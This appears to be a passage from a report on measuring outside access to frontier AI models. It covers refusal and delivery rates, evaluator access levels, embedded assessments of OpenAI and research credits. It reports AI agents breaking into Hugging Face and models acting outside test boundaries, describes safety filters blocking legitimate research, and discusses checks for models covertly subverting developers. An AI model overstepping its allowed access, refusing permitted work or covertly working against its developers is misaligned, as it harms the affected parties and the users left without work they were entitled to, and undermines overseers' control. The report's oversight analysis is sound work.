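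In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on Epoch's own cyber index. Epoch and AISI use different tests and different ways of deciding that one model matches another, so this figure does not establish a reversal. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, did not estimate a lag in months. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. All three organisations agree that a gap remains, but only AISI's comparison with its own earlier tests indicates whether it is growing or shrinking.

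How far researchers who use open models trail the frontier also depends on their hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary desktop computer. Epoch reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. A student with one such card may therefore be up to a year behind, while a well-funded laboratory that can run any open model is four months behind. A survey that records only whether researchers "use open weights" would count both in the same group.

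### Counting models by type of release

A simpler approach is to count models by how developers release them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* does this with Epoch AI's list of notable models. In 2025, 45 of the 95 models on the list, or 47%, were available through an API. The next most common release type was open weights without restrictions on use. The report says API-only releases have risen steadily since 2020.

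The list is a poor sample for measuring access to the frontier. Epoch selects notable models by hand, for reasons that include historical importance and citations as well as performance. OpenAI alone accounts for 19 of the 2025 models. If a company releases one product in three sizes and all three qualify, it adds three API models to the count without restricting access to any model.

Epoch AI also labels a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training computation when it came out, according to its documentation. Counting release types within that subset would come closer to measuring outsiders' access to the frontier, although a model can be capable without an enormous training run. A better design would follow the same developers every year and record whether each one's best known model was downloadable, on general sale, limited to selected users or unreleased.

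Even that count would miss models the public doesn't know about. Epoch's table can list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as "unreleased" only because the company announced it. If developers became more secretive about their internal models, the table would list fewer unreleased ones.

### When safeguards refuse legitimate research

Researchers can buy access to a model and find that it refuses the work they wanted it for. The complaints described earlier are useful leads, but they can't show how often this happens, because people who meet no refusals have little reason to write about it.

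One of the complaints shows how hard it is to tell why a request was blocked. A researcher asked Fable to update a branch of an experiment's code with changes already merged into the project, and raised a possible change to the model's design. Fable's filter blocked the request. The researcher removed the mention of an unusual architecture, suspecting it was the cause, but the filter blocked the request again. The conversation had begun with an Opus model, so something in the earlier messages might have triggered the filter. The earlier commenter who had no trouble with Fable was also working on an unusual architecture, but had started new conversations and used neutral language.

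A third person found that a reply about spiking neural networks, which imitate the signals between brain cells, triggered the filter in one interface but not in the API or Anthropic's coding tool. The biological vocabulary may have triggered it. The first researcher had stopped using Fable for such work, partly because they feared the model might silently do it badly, so a record of refusals would not include the tasks they never sent.

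A fair test would send the same set of legitimate requests to each new model, always in a new conversation and through each interface, and repeat every request several times. The set should include ordinary coding tasks for comparison. It should also record which model answered. According to mythos.one, Fable 5.1 declines some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences and passes others to an Opus model. The useful measure is then:

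delivery rate = requests answered by the model the researcher chose ÷ requests sent

Suppose a biologist sends Fable 100 requests, and it refuses 5 and passes 20 to Opus. The refusal rate is 5%, and the delivery rate, the share Fable answers itself, is 75%. She can't use Fable for the other quarter of her work, even though it is on the price list, so her recency gap for that work should be calculated from Opus or, if it is better, a competitor's model.

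Trusted-access programmes, such as the two for security work described earlier, can restore some of this. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with relaxed safeguards for vetted defenders and researchers. But RUSI reports that some security researchers were unsure what kind of access they had received and how much freedom they had to test the model. The security programmes are also a poor fit for researchers whose machine-learning experiments trip a filter, since they aren't asking to do security work. The delivery rate should therefore be measured twice for each field, once with an ordinary account and once with the best access a researcher in that field can apply for.

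## Tracking access granted to evaluators, government institutes and selected researchers

Evaluators and government institutes get access to models through private agreements. Price lists and documentation show what access ordinary customers have, but the terms of these agreements have to be pieced together from system cards, evaluators' reports, official letters and press coverage. A log with one row per evaluator and model keeps the terms comparable.

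| Column | What to record |
|---|---|
| Days | Working days of access before release, and the number of people testing |
| Version | Early checkpoint (a copy saved during training), final candidate or released model |
| Safeguards | Which ones were off: refusal training, filters on prompts and replies, or both |
| Reasoning traces | Raw, summarised or none |
| Internal information | Training data, the developer's own test results, incident records, talks with staff |
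| Publication | What the developer can cut or block, and how long the evaluator must wait |
| Outcome | Tested, refused, offered only after release, or unknown |

The model version needs its own column because a developer may keep changing the model while outsiders test it. By its own account in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI avoided this problem with o3 by giving outside assessors access to both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

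"Safeguards off" can mean a helpful-only model, the normal model with its filters disabled, or something in between. In a post of 4 August about outside cyber tests, OpenAI (2026) mentions "custom configurations, including lowered safeguards", which could be any of these. If a log records only "off", readers can't tell which version the testers used.

### Three access levels and the EU Code

Charnock and colleagues sort evaluators' access into three levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one below.

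| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Sampling before release, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, reasoning traces, filters that evaluators can switch off | Fine-tuning, log probabilities, sampling controls, the filters' responses | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective, direct tests of the filters |
| Information | Topics in the training data, the system prompt, the safeguards and their performance, brief statements about internal tests | How the developer ran its tests, settings used in deployment | Detailed make-up of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts |
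| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 when, for example, a release decision depends on the evaluation.

The levels are meant to clarify the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies that sign the Code should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code describes three standards a company might follow, which Charnock and colleagues match to their levels: best practice (AL1), the state of the art (AL2) and "more innovative" processes (AL3). It specifies at least 20 business days for most evaluations. For monitoring after release, it specifies that evaluators should get the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with the models' reasoning. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators need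 the same versions before release, since the cost and the security risk are similar. This reading is sensible, but they concede that the Code can be read in other ways.

The matching is weakest on time. AL1 is supposed to describe accepted practice, yet the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Even an evaluator who had a model's full weights for a week would not reach AL1. If the log gave each row one overall level, nearly every row might be recorded as "below AL1", and the log could fail to show ten years of real changes in access.

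It is better to record model access and information as separate levels, and time as a number of days. Charnock and colleagues argue that the three can't replace one another. For example, a full description of the training data won't reliably help an evaluator find a hidden backdoor that would be much easier to detect from the model's internals. But more model access can partly make up for less time, since log probabilities let an evaluator get the same precision from fewer samples.

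### Sample rows from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. But the next year, METR and Apollo tested GPT-4o after its text version was public, according to a passage from OpenAI's report on the model quoted in the forum post *GPT-4o system card*. Apollo Research's list of its evaluations, *Scheming research*, has an entry for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rows below draw on these and a few other sources, and a question mark means that the source doesn't give the detail.

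| Evaluator | Model | Days | Version | Safeguards | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside teams, unnamed | GPT-4 (2023) | ?, before release | Early checkpoints | ? | ? |
| METR | GPT-4o (2024) | ?, after text release | ? | ? | Summary in OpenAI's system card |
| METR | o3 (2025) | ?, before release | Early checkpoints and final candidates | ? | OpenAI reports findings "where possible and relevant" |
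| Apollo | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | A week or less, before release | ? | ? | ? |
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | ?, before release | ? | Off | ? |
| Apollo | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | ? | Compared with pre-release checkpoints | ? | Summary on Apollo's website |
| UK AI Security Institute | GPT-6 Astra (2026) | ?, before release | ? | ? | ? |
| UK AI Security Institute | Mythos 5.1 (2026) | None before release | None | None | Nothing to publish |

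Full system cards and evaluators' reports should fill some of the gaps. The table has no columns for reasoning traces or internal information because the sources don't cover them for these tests. Charnock and colleagues do cite a 2025 evaluation in which OpenAI gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That statement counts as a very small amount of internal information.

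If the entries are right, METR's access improved between 2024, when it tested after release, and 2025. Its access to a version without safeguards in 2026 might not be a further gain, because the question mark for o3 leaves open whether METR tested that model without safeguards too. The trend also depends on the starting date. If the period starts with GPT-4, outside testers got early checkpoints at both the start and the end, and the 2024 test looks like an exception.

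The column most relevant to the testers' complaints about shrinking time contains only one number. Even a full column could mislead, because a larger team can do much more in the same number of days. Charnock and colleagues assume constant staffing when they compare time frames, but staffing differs enormously between real evaluations. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in the end, which amounts to at most 18 person-days there. There was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard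 to understand.

That investigation also doesn't fit the log very well, since it concerned an incident and not a particular model. A METR report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's model development, linked in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), doesn't fit well either. Rows for such work should name the company and the question studied, and any count of models tested should exclude them.

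### The UK AI Security Institute in September 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, and that similar American bodies did get access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which began two days after Mythos 5.1's.

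Within one week, AISI got early access to one frontier model but not another. AISI is unlikely to have become less competent or trustworthy in between. Its exclusion seems to have depended on its location, as with the June order that cut foreign nationals off from Fable 5.

AISI could presumably still test Fable 5.1, the version with stricter safeguards, on the day it went on sale, like any other customer. It therefore lost early access and the more useful version, but not all access to the model.

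On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to a Politico report cited by ITPro, the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Politico's sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro published its article.

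If the official is right, the policy needn't exclude AISI. The institute could test a model second if the American tests finished early enough, which would be consistent with its access to GPT-6 Astra. But if a company plans to release a model soon after the American tests end, testing second may leave AISI with very little time or none. The log should therefore record the date each institute's access began, because an entry of only "tested before release" would not show a drop from four weeks of access to two days.

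AISI's access can only be given as a range because the status of three September models is unconfirmed. Of the five models mentioned here, the institute tested between one (GPT-6 Astra) and four before release, or 20% to 80%. The result is clearer for Anthropic alone. AISI had never before been left out of the company's pre-release tests, so its share fell from 100% to either 0% or 50% in September. This counts as narrower access if the rule for breadth is applied to models instead of organisations. However, Anthropic's two September models are a very small sample, and choosing September after hearing about the exclusion is what a plan fixed in advance is supposed to prevent.

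American institutes' access moved the other way, at least in priority. In 2024, OpenAI promised the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, early access to its next frontier model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. By September 2026, the American government was reportedly asking to test every frontier model before other governments could. Tracking all "government institutes" in a single row would hide these opposite trends.

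### Employee-like access, as promised and as agreed

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer, with access meant to resemble an employee's. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to bring in such evaluators. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same, with "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to cover and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the principles gives the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them.

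The first agreements followed on 16 November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies how AI models behave and builds tools for examining them, and Goodfire works on interpretability. The terms below come mainly from Transluce's announcement and from long passages of OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

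| Assessor | Length | Task | What it can see | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Six people for four months | Check whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and results, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to cut confidential details |
| METR | ? | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | ? |
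| Transluce | Six weeks | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | Its own report, after OpenAI's cuts, with nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | ? | Monitor and debug training runs | The internals of models | Findings as the work goes on, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. OpenAI and METR had also reached a preliminary agreement on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but had not settled its scope.

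These are large gains over a week of sampling. Transluce's six weeks from early December contain 30 weekdays, or 28 without Christmas and New Year's Day. That is more than the Code's 20 days, though the Code covers evaluations of a model and Transluce is mostly reviewing OpenAI's tests. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will spend roughly 500 person-days.

Access is also uneven across the pilots. Transluce gets internal test material and transcripts, which Charnock and colleagues place at AL3, but its announcement doesn't mention log probabilities or fine-tuning, so its access to the model itself may be no deeper than AL1. Goodfire works on model internals, which is also AL3 access. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had not seen any outside evaluator try this kind of work on a closed model. But Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so it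 looks more like a contractor than an independent check. A log that counted Goodfire as an ordinary evaluator would record a breakthrough in white-box evaluation that may do little to hold the company to account.

None of this matches the access an employee has. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access "is not comparable" to that level. In an October proposal quoted by Mother Jones, METR said that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's first assessment is narrower than that proposal. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, is quoted by NPR as saying that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees.

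Apollo's conversations with OpenAI staff come with further conditions. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Otherwise, Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but not reveal the information itself.

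OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company describes the access as "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". That appears accurate from the outside, but "some" leaves the extent of the access unclear. OpenAI also says the pilots support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessments. The pilots could well satisfy that agreement and still fall short of Altman's promise.

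Some of the harshest criticism of OpenAI comes from former employees. thezvi quotes three safety researchers whom the company had recently fired, all closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. One of them, Mikita Balesni, describes watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had already promised far more. The three know the company from the inside but have an obvious grievance, so the log should attribute these claims to them until a document or an assessor confirms them.

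### The dispute between Apollo and OpenAI

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly in early December that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". It adds that Apollo had already said the terms fell below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

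Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access the company planned to give at the start, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). He said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during the talks. Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

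The two accounts are more similar than they sound. Chen's list centres on a single reinforcement learning run, which is one part of one model's training, even if it is the most important part. The accounts differ on whether this narrow focus is a reasonable place to begin or a limit that will make the assessment worthless.

Something like this was possible under Apollo's own terms. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported when Apollo announced the pilot that access would cover only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI could withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it was unfavourable. Apollo still called the pilot an ambitious first step. However, OpenAI's announcement promised more than one model for the first stage ("selected public and unreleased models"). If Apollo's access stayed at one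 run throughout that stage, Meinke would have a strong case.

How much the narrow scope matters depends on the claim. Apollo is supposed to assess four:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not draw out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

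A single run could refute the first claim by showing one clear case of training that rewards subversion. It can't confirm that claim for the company's other models, and it has little bearing on the third claim, which requires records of how OpenAI's staff use the models. Nightingale's researchers predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion, which seems likely for those claims unless OpenAI widens the scope.

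The log should have two dated entries, one for the access announced in November and one for the access Apollo reports having received. The gap between them would be a useful measure. Transluce has made this comparison easier for its own access by committing to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions.

### Credits, costs and safe harbour

Researchers without a contract depend on programmes they can apply to. The recommendations in Mozilla's 2024 report are a usable baseline for the terms of these programmes, but credits need a separate entry. In 2025, the Foundation Model Transparency Index found that five of 13 companies had a published procedure for credits.

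That count doesn't show who could get the credits or how much use they covered. A row for each programme should record the date, who may apply (including from which countries), the models covered, the size of the credit, and the numbers of applicants and awards. Eligibility can matter more than the size of the credit, since Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to verified organisations and a student with a generous credit still can't use it. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program takes requests for continued access to models the company has retired. This partly provides the stable versions Mozilla recommended, but only to researchers whose requests succeed.

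A credit in dollars is also hard to compare over time, since tests of AI agents use far more tokens than tests of chatbots. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes. Take two invented studies:

- **Chat test:** 1,000 questions, five times each, with 500 tokens read and 1,000 written per answer. The cost is $20 + $200 = $220.
- **Agent test:** 200 tasks, five times each, with 500,000 tokens read and 50,000 written per attempt. The cost is $4,000 + $2,000 = $6,000.

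A $1,000 credit would pay for four runs of the chat test but only 166 attempts of the agent test, not enough to try each task once. The agent test would take a manageable 12% of a $50,000 grant, but comparing three equally expensive models at three settings each would cost $54,000, not including staff pay. The same number of tokens would cost half as much at the price Google set for Gemini 4 Argon from December, so whether the study is affordable can depend on the choice of model.

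The credit and grant in this example are invented, and real ones vary. The log should record how many runs of a fixed study a credit buys on the best available model. If the credit stays at $1,000 while the typical safety study moves from chat to agents, the programme becomes much less useful, even though its terms haven't changed.

Contracted evaluators often don't pay these costs themselves. OpenAI is covering Transluce's computing costs during the pilot, although Transluce and its staff take no payment from the company. An outsider who wanted to repeat Transluce's tests on a released model would need other funding.

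A safe harbour matters most to people without an agreement, since a contract usually settles what its signatories may do. The log should record separately whether a policy protects researchers from lawsuits, whether it protects them from losing their accounts, and whether it covers jailbreaks as well as ordinary security bugs, because a policy might do only some of these. Each entry should include the date and a saved copy of the policy's text.

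Even a good policy protects researchers only from the company that wrote it. In its August post, OpenAI disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which the models acted outside the test's intended boundaries. If a model under evaluation damages someone else's server, OpenAI's promise not to sue won't stop the server's owner from suing. As agents get more capable, good-faith researchers may therefore need insurance or a change in the law, as well as more protective terms of service.

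### Tests and refusals that nobody publishes

Public sources record only some of the access granted. According to Hurel and colleagues, AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, so anyone who compiles a log of its work can compare the number of models listed with that total. Most evaluators provide no such total.

If a log misses unpublished tests, it can show a rise when the true number has fallen. Suppose evaluators carry out 20 tests in one year and publish five, then carry out 16 two years later and publish eight. The log would show a 60% rise, although the number of tests fell by 20%. Unreported refusals can make access appear to worsen when it hasn't changed. If developers turn down ten requests every year, but the press reports one in the first year and five in the last, the log will show five times as many refusals. This is a real risk for the 2026 entries, because the Hugging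 Face incident made evaluators' access a news story.

Evaluators also have reasons to keep quiet. They need the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model, and Chen's reply to Meinke shows that a public complaint during negotiations can annoy the people who decide. METR, Goodfire and Transluce did not answer TechCrunch's questions about the dispute or declined to comment. They may have been satisfied, been restricted by their agreements, or preferred to negotiate in private, so the log should record their reason as unknown.

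Some findings will stay private even when the test itself is public knowledge. Transluce has access to at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it. OpenAI receives the report before release, and the unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A log of access should record this as a test with restricted publication, which a count of published evaluations would omit.

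Comparing two independent lists gives a rough idea of how many tests are missing. One list could come from system cards and the other from evaluators' own reports. If the first has n₁ tests, the second has n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

With 12 tests on the first list, 10 on the second and 8 on both, the estimate is 15 tests in total. Together the lists contain 14 different tests, which suggests that only one is missing. But the formula assumes that a test on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. That is probably false because confidential tests will be absent from both lists, so the true number could be much higher.

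A yearly count from the evaluators would be more reliable. Each could tell a neutral body how many models it asked to test, how many it was given, how long it had to test them and how many requests the developer refused. The body would publish only totals for each developer. Some agreements may forbid even that. Evaluators bound by them could answer "cannot say", and the body would publish ranges instead of exact totals. Public institutes can give more detail when a parliament asks. De Zoete's letter to a committee chair put on record both AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's explanation for withholding Mythos 5.1.
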